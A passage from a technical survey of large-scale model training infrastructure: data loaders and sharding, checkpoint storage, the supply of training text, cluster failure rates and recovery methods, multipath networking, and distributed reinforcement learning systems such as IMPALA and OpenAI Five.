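| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 |

Training sets grew about 50-fold between GPT-3 and Llama 3, but the later runs in the table used at most 2.3 times as much text as Llama 3. The counts are roughly comparable at best, because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), on a Korean-English model, reports 12.5 trillion tokens but estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under other models' methods. Some totals also include repeated text. Beam had only 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and was trained on its code an average of 2.3 times.

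### Giving every worker different text

Hugging Face's online report *FineWeb* describes a 44 TB dataset of the same name. Developers split a dataset this large into many files, called shards, so that many machines can read it at once. A passage's address consists of its dataset, its shard and its position within the shard.

They also shuffle the data. When Reflection packed long documents into consecutive passages, one document could dominate several batches in a row, causing sudden dips in the loss and spikes in the gradient. Cutting long documents into pieces and scattering them made training smoother.

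The program that reads the data, called the data loader, then has to give each copy of the model a different part of every batch. Suppose the shuffled order begins with passages 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6 and 4, and a batch contains four passages:

| | Two copies of the model | Four copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 5 and 2; 8 and 1 | 5; 2; 8; 1 |
| Batch 2 | 7 and 3; 6 and 4 | 7; 3; 6; 4 |

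The batches are the same in both cases because the order does not depend on the number of copies. If a run fails after batch 1, the loader needs only the number of completed batches to resume with passage 7, even if fewer chips are available than before.

This becomes harder when the loader cuts documents into passages during training. The contents of the millionth passage then depend on the length of every earlier document, so a simple loader would have to process them all again after a failure. Reflection avoided the problem by preparing all its passages, each 16,384 tokens long, in advance and in training order. The loader only had to read the next ones in the list. This also let the company check the whole dataset before using any chips, and replace text the model had not yet reached when better data arrived.

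Developers who often change their data must repeat a lot of work if they prepare it all in advance. *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes a loader that packs text during training but divides the data into a fixed number of streams, regardless of how many chips are used. Each checkpoint saves the small amount of unfinished work in every stream. The team tested the loader by stopping the training of a 1-billion-parameter model and resuming it on different numbers of GPUs. The batches were identical and the loss curves overlapped, whereas a standard loader produced different batches and a different loss curve each time.

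### Small text, large checkpoints

Reading text requires very little bandwidth. Beam's training used 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. If each token is a 4-byte number, the average for the whole cluster was

(23.8 × 10^12 × 4 bytes) / (21.9 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 50 MB per second

Information stored alongside the tokens would raise this rate somewhat. But a single solid-state drive (SSD) of the kind used in *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) can read 6.7 GB per second, more than 130 times as much.

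Checkpoints are far larger. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives a size of 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. Training needs 16 bytes per parameter, but the checkpoint leaves out the 2-byte gradient because the next batch replaces it. A full Beam checkpoint took up 7.7 TB, and Reflection saved one every 250 updates.

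Each update used about 50 million tokens, so the run had about 473,000 updates, and 250 updates took 17 minutes on average. With a 7.7 TB checkpoint every 250 updates, Reflection would have written nearly 15,000 TB of checkpoints over the whole run, compared with about 95 TB of tokens read. Writing each checkpoint at 50 GB per second would take two and a half minutes, so the run would take about 15% longer if training stopped for each write.

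Large training runs copy each checkpoint to the servers' ordinary memory, then write it to storage while training continues. Andersen and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, saving an 18 GiB checkpoint every 100 updates. Training ran at 89% of its normal speed when checkpoints were written in the background, and at 70% when it had to wait for each write.

Reading a checkpoint after a failure can also overload the storage, because every copy of the model needs the same parameters. At ByteDance, one worker reads each part and sends it to the others over the cluster's network.

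These demands explain why companies build storage far larger than their text requires. Meta's Tectonic system for Llama 3 offers 240 PB (240,000 TB) of storage on 7,500 servers with SSDs. It sustains 2 TB per second and peaks at 7 TB per second. At 4 bytes per token, the 15.6 trillion training tokens would fill only 0.03% of that capacity. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the bursts of checkpoint writing, which briefly used all the available bandwidth, as a major challenge.

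DeepSeek released its storage system, 3FS (Fire-Flyer File System), as open source in 2025. In the company's test, 180 storage servers, each with 16 SSDs, together delivered about 7.3 TB per second to more than 500 machines. 3FS spreads each file over many drives and keeps extra copies in case a drive fails. It reads scattered passages fast enough that developers do not have to rewrite the dataset in shuffled order.

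Smaller clusters can run with much less storage. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a system that started with two storage units holding almost 3 PB. Together they can write up to 310 GB per second, enough to save a checkpoint of Beam's size in 25 seconds.

### Images, sound and video

A typical ImageNet photograph takes up about 85 times as much space as a C4 document, and a three-dimensional medical scan can exceed 100 MB. Yet even for these kinds of data, Andersen and colleagues found that reading from storage took at most 7% of the time needed to process a batch. Turning compressed files into numbers a model can use took much longer, up to 83% of the time for medical scans. They tested with SSDs, so slower storage could still cause delays.

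Video expands the most when decompressed. An hour of high-definition video takes about 2 GB when compressed to 5 megabits per second, but about 670 GB as separate uncompressed images, at 30 per second and 6.2 MB each. Developers therefore cannot fully prepare video in advance, the way Reflection prepared text, and must decode it during training.

*MegaScale-Data* (2025), which describes a ByteDance data loader, identifies memory as the main limit when training on many sources at once, because many loading processes hold duplicate data for every source. ByteDance moved the loading into separate shared processes and kept spare loaders ready to take over after a failure.

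### Data that stay with their owners

The systems described so far store data on thousands of servers for capacity and speed, but one company controls the storage, and any worker can read any passage. Federated learning lets a developer train on data it is not allowed to collect, which remain with owners such as hospitals or phone users. The developer sends the model to each owner's machine, which trains it locally and returns only an update. Nobody can shuffle examples between owners, so one machine may see only a single hospital's patients or a single person's messages.

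### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; updated 2024) estimated the amount of text on the web. It put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these figures gives about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure raised the central estimate to 510 trillion.

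| Source | Central estimate, trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 | Not estimated |
| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 | Not estimated |

Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10% to 40% of de-duplicated web text is good enough to use, but training on it several times can be like having three to five times as much. These adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving a stock equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a forecast of available compute and concluded that a single training run would probably need the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as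 the central estimate. If developers trained models on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, this would happen about a year earlier.

The disclosed figures have since fallen behind that trend, which would have reached almost 60 trillion tokens in 2026. The forecast could still be right, because the companies with the largest training runs often keep their datasets secret. Slower growth could also be a sign of scarcity. *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a Chinese model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, called high-quality human data increasingly limited. Reflection discarded 91% of its English and technical web text but repeated much of what remained, which suggests that good text runs short well before text in general.

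Patel and Han point out that larger models may need less selective data. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one may learn more from a big, mixed dataset than from repeating a small, excellent one many times. If so, developers could filter less strictly and use more of the web. Private messages and social media posts might add another 2,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues expected that using them would delay the data shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies control different parts of this data.

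The main alternative is synthetic data, which is text that models write for training. SK Telecom used both its own models and stronger open ones to write new training text for A.X K2, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Developers distinguish such text from the machine-written pages that now fill parts of the web. DeepSeek, for example, filtered out automatically generated pages when preparing the data for V4.

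Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that nobody can reliably verify the quality of synthetic general writing and that models write less varied language than people do. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that repeatedly training models on their own output makes that output increasingly uniform, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Patel and Han regard the effectiveness of synthetic data as crucial to whether pretraining keeps improving, but they did not test it.

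Synthetic text also takes compute to produce. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training a model of the same size on it. If only one token in ten passes the checks, each usable token takes 20 FLOP per parameter to generate, more than three times the compute needed to train on it.

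## 2022 to 2026: Keeping a run going on 10,000 and then 100,000 chips

Google trained its PaLM language model on 6,144 chips in 2022, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 in 2026. In synchronous training, one broken chip can stop the whole cluster. Larger clusters break down more often and take longer to restart. In 2026 Meta calculated that a conventional run on 100,000 GPUs would spend more than half its time recovering from failures.

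### Why larger clusters fail more often

Suppose a cluster has N servers, and each one fails independently r times a day on average. The cluster then averages Nr failures a day, so the average time between failures is 1/(Nr) days. With ten times as many equally reliable servers, that time falls to a tenth.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, checked this against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100 GPUs between them. On the larger cluster, there were 6.5 failures a day for every 1,000 servers of eight GPUs each. Predictions from that rate closely matched the actual failures of jobs on 32 to about 4,000 GPUs. The same formula gives these times for other sizes:

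| GPUs | Servers | Failures per day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.0065 | 154 days |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 13 | 1.8 hours |
| 98,304 | 12,288 | 80 | 18 minutes |
| 131,072 | 16,384 | 106 | 14 minutes |

Hardware failures affected 0.2% of the jobs on that cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of its GPU time. Most jobs were small, but the few large ones used most of the chips and failed most often.

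Failures are not fully independent, however. The cluster's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day as software bugs and bad network links came and went. Some servers also failed repeatedly, and no single check showed why. Kokolis and colleagues found 24 of these "lemon" servers in the larger cluster and 16 in the smaller one. Removing them reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

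### How often to save a checkpoint

After a failure, a run restarts from its latest checkpoint and repeats everything it did since. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but saving them takes time. Let δ be the time training pauses for each save, T the time between saves, and M the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so repeated work takes up a share of about T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when

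T = √(2δM)

This is the Young–Daly rule, which supercomputer operators used long before large language models. For a save that takes 30 seconds, it gives

failure every 3 hours: √(2 × 30 × 10,800) ≈ 805 seconds, or about 13 minutes

failure every 18 minutes: √(2 × 30 × 1,080) ≈ 255 seconds, or about 4 minutes

The run loses about 7.5% of its time in the first case and 24% in the second. Saving more or less often than the rule suggests makes the second case worse:

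| Time between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 25% | 6% | 31% |
| 4.2 minutes | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| 15 minutes | 3% | 42% | 45% |

With the best interval between checkpoints, the fraction of time lost is √(2δ/M), where δ is the pause to save a checkpoint and M is the mean time between failures. Cutting the pause from 30 seconds to 3 therefore offsets a tenfold increase in the failure rate, which is why large runs save checkpoints in the background.

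These figures leave out the restart itself. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, use a formula that includes a restart time R:

T = δ + √(δ² + 2δ(M + R))

If the cluster runs for 18 minutes between failures and each restart takes 10 minutes, the best checkpoint interval rises from 4.2 minutes to 5.8. But the run still loses those 10 minutes at every failure, whatever the interval.

### From PaLM to Llama 3

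Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on two groups of 3,072 TPUs. In its 2022 paper on the model, Google reported a utilisation of 46.2%. The main problem it described came from the training process, not the hardware. The loss jumped suddenly about 20 times. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 updates before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches. The same batches caused no jump when the team started from a different checkpoint, so bad text alone did not explain the jumps.

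ByteDance's MegaScale system, described in 2024, trained a model of GPT-3's size on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% utilisation. At that speed, training on 300 billion tokens would take less than two days, compared with the 34 days that Narayanan and colleagues had projected for 1,024 GPUs. During a production run of several weeks, ByteDance had to repair and restart training more than 100 times.

Meta's Llama 3 paper, also from 2024, gave the most detailed account of failures up to then. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for example to update firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware, and more than half to the GPUs and their memory. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, because software handled the other restarts.

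Even so, the run's effective training time, the share of clock time in which it made progress, was above 90%. With a stop every three hours, this means the run lost less than about 18 minutes per stop on average, including the time spent repeating work.

### ByteRobust: replace first, diagnose later

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor system, ByteRobust, which kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs at up to 97% effective training time.

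Many failures at ByteDance produced an error message that pointed to a machine, but the ones that wasted the most computing time often produced no message. When one chip hangs, every other chip has to wait for it, and standard communication software times out only after 30 or 60 minutes. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half tracing one such case by hand.

ByteRobust looks for a hang when the network traffic of a job stays at zero for ten minutes. It then works as follows:

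1. It records which functions each training process is executing on every machine.
2. It groups identical records. The large groups are probably healthy machines waiting for something, and the small groups are suspects.
3. It finds a group of machines that the suspects share, such as all the stages of one pipeline.
4. It removes the whole group and restarts training with replacements.

In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines from a stalled pipeline, and several days of testing then showed that two of them had defective cores. The other four were healthy, but losing four machines for a few days wastes far less computing time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a diagnosis.

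The replacements come from a pool of standby machines that have already passed their tests and loaded the software. ByteRobust also copies the training state to other machines' memory after every update, which slows training by less than 0.9%. It stores each copy outside the group of machines it might remove together, so removing a pipeline does not also remove its backup.

Developers cause some interruptions by changing code or data. These changes made up 17.3% of the incidents that ByteDance recorded over three months, across jobs of all sizes. ByteRobust delays non-urgent changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours, so that one restart both recovers the run and applies the changes. If training fails again after a change, ByteRobust restores the old code.

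Simple remedies fixed most failures. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine that had failed a routine check fixed 33% of failures, restarting without changes fixed another 23%, and going back to older code fixed 9%.

### Why a restart takes ten minutes

Meta ran a later job on about 32,000 GPUs at 95% to 97% effective training time, according to Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, roughly half the rate in the Llama 3 run. They had these causes:

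| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections, including drives and GPUs | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
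| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

Faulty GPU computation had been the leading cause in earlier runs, but it fell to fourth after Meta fixed particular faults and began isolating malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. A firmware bug that prevented drives from accepting new data accounted for part of the second row.

Conventional recovery was good enough at this size, but Meta found it slowed as the cluster grew. Finding a replacement server can take up to five minutes, though keeping standbys ready removes most of that. All the GPUs then have to set up their connections again, which took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. The first update after a restart takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load data. In total, a restart at 98,000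 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after much work to shorten it. Salpekar and colleagues did not repeat these measurements to average out chance variation, because each one occupied so many GPUs.

If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and recovery takes 10, only 8 minutes are left for training:

8 / 18 = 44%

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it leaves out the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. If each save paused training for 30 seconds and the run used the Young–Daly rule to set the interval between saves, effective training time would be about 29% of the total.

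### Letting the healthy copies continue

Data parallelism already trains several copies of the model at once, and Meta uses those copies to keep a run going when a GPU fails. In its test, 98,304 H100s held 12 copies, each spread over 8,192 GPUs. Meta's system takes only the affected copy offline, and the other 11 continue.

Meta also spreads the copies of the model over four buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, so Meta keeps each copy's frequent internal communication inside one building and sends only the gradients that copies share between buildings.

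Recovery works as follows:

1. The healthy copies notice the failure when a gradient exchange has not finished after 60 seconds.
2. The leading GPU in each copy asks the copy's other GPUs whether they all received the complete gradient. If they did, the copy updates its parameters. If not, it discards the gradient and repeats the update.
3. The healthy copies form a new ring without the failed copy and continue training with eleven twelfths of the usual batch.
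4. Meanwhile the failed copy replaces its broken server, restarts its software and reconnects its own GPUs.
5. When it is ready, it fetches the current parameters and optimiser values from the healthy copies and rejoins the ring.

In the last step, the returning copy fetches the parameters while the others are already computing the next gradient, so it would always be one update behind. Meta solves this by having the returning copy contribute a gradient of zero.

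Suppose a parameter is 5.0 after update 99. During update 100, three healthy copies compute gradients of 2, 3 and 4 for it, while a fourth copy is still fetching the value 5.0. The fourth copy sends 0, and the all-reduce gives all four the same total, 9. With a learning rate of 0.1, every copy subtracts 0.9 and arrives at 4.1. The fourth copy is now up to date without having processed any text, and it contributes its own gradient to update 101.

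This works only if the returning GPUs can fetch the data in less time than an update takes, which is about 20 seconds. They therefore copy it directly from the memory of many healthy servers, over a different network from the one that carries gradients.

Meta also had to replace the software that connects the copies. Nvidia's standard library lets the GPUs control their own exchanges, which is fast, but it fixes the list of participants at the start. In Meta's version, the CPUs manage the list of participants and handle errors, while the GPUs still move and add the data. This version was about as fast as the standard library in tests with up to 16 participants.

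Running more copies of the model, each on fewer chips, would reduce the capacity lost with each failure, but each copy's chips would still have to store the whole model. Meta settled on 10 to 20 copies and moved some of the optimiser values into the servers' ordinary memory.

### How good is the 80% figure?

Salpekar and colleagues assume that rebuilding a copy still takes 10 minutes but stops the other copies for only 3. For the remaining 7 minutes, the cluster runs at eleven twelfths of its speed:

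(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The published formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, evidently a misprint, since it would give 68%.)

The GPUs in Meta's test each sustained about 450 teraFLOP per second, or 44 exaFLOP per second together. At that speed, a run of Grok 4's estimated size, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take 131 days without failures, 163 days at 80% effective training time and 294 days at 44%.

But Meta calculated the 80% rather than measuring it over a long run. It tested the system at full size only once, briefly, by deliberately shutting down one copy. The other copies stopped for about 3 minutes. About 45 seconds of that came from software that prevents sudden changes in power use when all the GPUs stop at once, and another 45 seconds came from a bug. When the copy returned, the next update took about 100 seconds longer than usual. Together, these delays came to more than four and a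 half minutes, which would give an effective training time of about 72%. Meta had found ways to remove the two 45-second delays, which would bring the total close to 3 minutes, but had not yet repeated the test.

The 18-minute interval is less certain. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they do not show how they reached it. For 98,304 GPUs, the failure rate in their own table gives 51 minutes. The rate for Meta's older A100 cluster gives exactly 18 minutes, so the figure may come from there. Lee and colleagues use the Llama 3 rate to project one failure every 30 minutes for 96,000 GPUs.

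| Time between failures | All copies restart | Healthy copies continue |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 51 minutes | 80% | 93% |

A new cluster that spans several buildings may well fail more often per server than an established one. But if it were as reliable as the 32,000-GPU job, conventional recovery would reach 80%, and Meta's method would shorten the run by about 14% instead of 45%.

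### Does a missing copy harm the model?

While a copy is offline, each update uses a smaller batch, so its gradient is noisier. To see whether this harms the model, Meta trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 256 GPUs. In the harshest test, the team took three copies offline at a time for 4,000 updates, and did this twice in every 11,000 updates.

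The loss fluctuated more while copies were missing, but over the whole run neither the loss nor the scores on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text differed noticeably from those of an undisturbed run. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy copies smoothed out the fluctuations. With 11 of 12 copies healthy, this lowers the learning rate by about 4%.

Losing a twelfth of a batch is a mild disturbance by the standards of batch-size research, so the result is plausible for larger models too. But Meta's full-size test, which used a model with several trillion parameters, all active for every token, was too short to show any effect on the finished model. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that almost no company could afford to train such a model twice for comparison.

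An alternative, proposed by Lee and colleagues, is to give each part of the batch to several groups of GPUs, in different orders. If one group fails, another computes the missing part, and the gradient stays complete. But each update takes two to three times as much computation, which would outweigh the benefit at 100,000 GPUs if Meta's figures are right. They designed the method for clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs, where they project a failure every 5 minutes and restarts that could take more than an hour. They have tested it only in simulations.

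### When a chip gives the wrong answer

A chip that keeps running but occasionally miscalculates is harder to deal with than one that stops. Engineers call such errors silent data corruption. All-reduce makes the problem worse because it spreads the faulty gradient to every copy of the model.

In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors of this kind, and engineers traced them to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 belonged to one expert in one layer, so the engineers could look up which server stored them and confirm the fault with diagnostic tools.

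Meta also built a test that runs a small training job on one server several times with the same data. The test turns off every optimisation that can change the order of calculations, so a healthy server should produce exactly the same checkpoint each time. If the checkpoints differ, the server may be faulty.

Faults that appear only in a large job are harder to reproduce. For these, ByteRobust repeats the failing job on small groups of machines, divided in two different ways. Wan and colleagues illustrate it with 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23:

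1. It divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines. The fault appears only in the group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15.
2. It divides them again, putting every sixth machine in the same group. The fault appears only in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19.
3. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups, so ByteRobust removes it.

The method finds the faulty machine in two rounds, provided that there is only one and that the fault reappears. It splits the model across chips in the same way as the original run, because a different pattern of work might hide the fault. Only 1.2% of the failures in ByteDance's largest jobs needed this method.

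### A network with hundreds of paths

Networks can also delay a run without failing completely. A training step may involve millions of transfers, and the chips must wait for the slowest one. Conventional networks send all the packets of a transfer along one path, so two transfers can collide on one link while other links are idle. When a link fails, the switches may need seconds or tens of seconds to find new routes.

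OpenAI developed a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and in May 2026 released it for others to use. MRC relies on an unusual network layout, which *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail.

Each GPU has a network connection of 800 gigabits per second. OpenAI can split it into eight connections of 100 gigabits, each leading to a separate parallel network. The total speed is the same, but a switch that has 64 ports at 800 gigabits has 512 ports at 100 gigabits. In a two-tier network, each switch in the lower tier uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the upper tier. If a switch has p ports, an upper switch can reach p lower ones, and each of those serves p/2 GPUs, so the network can connect p²/2 GPUs:

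| | One network at 800 gigabits | Eight networks at 100 gigabits |
|---|---|---|
| Ports per switch | 64 | 512 |
| GPUs that two tiers can connect | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| GPUs that three tiers can connect | 65,536 | Not needed |
| Switches on the longest path | 5 with three tiers, 7 with four | 3 |
| Capacity a GPU loses if one link between tiers fails | 3% | 0.4% |

Compared with a three-tier network, the new layout needs only three fifths as many switches per GPU and two thirds as many optical parts.

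MRC then has to spread the traffic evenly. For each connection, the sender typically chooses 128 to 256 paths, divided equally among the parallel networks, and sends successive packets along different ones. Every packet carries the memory address where its data belong, so the receiver can store packets in whatever order they arrive. The protocol has three ways of responding to trouble:

- If a switch is getting busy, it marks the packets passing through. The receiver reports the mark, and the sender avoids that path for a while.
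- If too much data arrives at one destination, the last switch cuts off the contents of a packet and forwards only its header. The receiver then asks for the data again immediately.
- If a packet disappears altogether, the sender assumes that the path has failed. It resends the packet another way and tests the old path from time to time until it works again.

The sender writes the full route into each packet, so the switches never have to calculate new routes. MRC can avoid a failed path within tens of microseconds.

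OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that several links between the two tiers could fail every minute without measurably slowing a training run. During a run on 75,000 GPUs, engineers restarted four upper-tier switches without coordinating with the people training the model. In another run, on 50,000 GPUs with four parallel networks instead of eight, a faulty optical part repeatedly cut one connection to each of three servers. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. OpenAI says that before MRC, losing the link between a GPU and its first switch would have ended the job.

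MRC cannot keep a run going when the optical part on the GPU's side fails, because all its connections go through that part. Araujo and colleagues had no large cluster for comparing MRC directly with the standard protocol, so they used small test systems, one of which had 64 GPUs.

A better network does not prevent most interruptions. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, switches and cables caused about 5% of them. Communication timeouts, some of which may also have started in the network, bring the total to 14%. A run on 100,000 GPUs still needs a quick way to recover from broken memory and faulty processors.

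### The largest disclosed runs

The clusters in these reports grew about 16-fold in four years:

| Disclosed | Run | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM | 6,144 TPUs |
| 2024 | MegaScale | 12,288 GPUs |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs |
| 2026 | Meta's job with the failure table | About 32,000 GPUs |
| 2026 | OpenAI's runs with MRC | 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs |
| 2026 | Meta's short test of its recovery method | 98,304 GPUs |
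| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | More than 100,000 GPUs |

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model was its largest training run and had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Stratechery that it was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", PC Gamer reported. On X, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the total at more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, with 400,000 more to come (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, 2026). PC Gamer took Huang to mean 100,000 server racks, but at 72 GPUs per rack that would be 7.2 million GPUs.

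OpenAI had already installed MRC at its Texas site by May, so the Astra run probably used it. Brockman's "first" refers to OpenAI's own runs; xAI had built a 100,000-GPU cluster earlier.

Chip counts understate the growth in computing power, because the chips have also become faster. In Nvidia's 2026 test of its parallel training software, each GB300 sustained about 1,060 teraFLOP per second, more than twice the speed of the H100s in Meta's test. With faster chips, each lost minute also wastes more computation. If GPUs failed as often as those in the Llama 3 run, a run on 400,000 of them would have a failure about every 7 minutes.

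## 2015 to 2026: Parallel training in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data during the run by attempting tasks, whereas pretraining uses data that exist before the run starts. Each attempt receives a reward, such as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and each update makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

Developers can therefore split the work between two groups of machines. The larger group runs the current model and records its attempts, called rollouts. The smaller group uses the rollouts to compute gradients and update the parameters. The groups exchange only rollouts and updated parameters, so the links between them can be much slower than the links within the smaller group.

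### AlphaZero and IMPALA

The first large systems copied DistBelief's design. In DeepMind's Gorila (2015) and the distributed version of A3C (2016), each worker played a game, computed its own gradient and sent it to a parameter server.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), used separate chips for playing games and for training. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network on them. Playing needed most of the chips because the program explored many possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 4 hours and 300,000 training updates.

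*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) turned the split between acting and learning into a general design. Machines called actors copy the latest parameters, play for a fixed number of steps and send the record to a learner, which processes many records at once on a GPU. With 500 CPUs and one GPU, IMPALA handled 250,000 video frames per second. A3C handled about 50,000 on 200 CPUs, or roughly half as many per CPU. Several learners, updating synchronously, can train large networks.

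### Correcting for outdated parameters

The learner may update the parameters several times while an actor is still playing. It computes its gradients with the current parameters, which avoids the outdated gradients of DistBelief, but the attempts still reflect the choices of an older model. IMPALA corrects for this with a method called V-trace, which weights each action by a ratio:

ratio = (probability under the current parameters) / (probability under the actor's parameters)

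Suppose a game offers two actions, A and B, and the actors record 100 choices:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actor's parameters | 80% | 20% |
| Probability under the current parameters | 40% | 60% |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 3 |
| Recorded choices | 80 | 20 |
| Choices weighted by the ratio | 40 | 60 |
| Choices weighted by the ratio, capped at 1 | 40 | 20 |

Weighting by the full ratios gives exactly the mix of choices that the current model would produce. But the ratios for the actions in an attempt are multiplied together. Twenty actions with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a weight of more than 3,000, so one game could dominate an update. V-trace therefore caps the ratios. In the last row, A makes up two thirds of the weighted choices, so the learner evaluates a compromise between the old model and the current one.

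The learner also trains an estimate, V(x), of the future reward from situation x. V-trace gives it this target for step s of an attempt:

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) (c_s × … × c_(t−1)) ρ_t (r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t))

The sum runs over the recorded steps t from s onwards. The reward at step t is r_t, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The last bracket measures how much better the step turned out than estimated. Both ρ and c are capped ratios. The cap on ρ determines which compromise the learner evaluates, while the cap on c affects only how fast it learns.

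### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its training system, in which CPUs ran the games, one pool of GPUs computed the actions, and another pool of up to 1,536 GPUs computed gradients and combined them by all-reduce. Training lasted ten months and used about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

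In an early version of OpenAI's system, each machine finished a whole game before sending its data, which could take two hours. By then, the learners had made thousands of updates, and gradients computed from the old data were often useless or destructive. OpenAI then had the machines send data about once a minute. The learners published a new version of the parameters every 32 updates. In smaller tests, using data about eight versions old significantly slowed learning. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so the learners needed a constant supply of fresh data.

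### One cycle with a language model

OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) are language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, reports that OpenAI trained o1 from GPT-4o and that the largest gains came in subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 80 GPUs for a typical run on mathematics problems. Their basic method resembles DeepSeek's GRPO (group relative policy optimisation):

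1. On 64 GPUs, the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems. Each answer can contain about 14,000 tokens, most of them reasoning.
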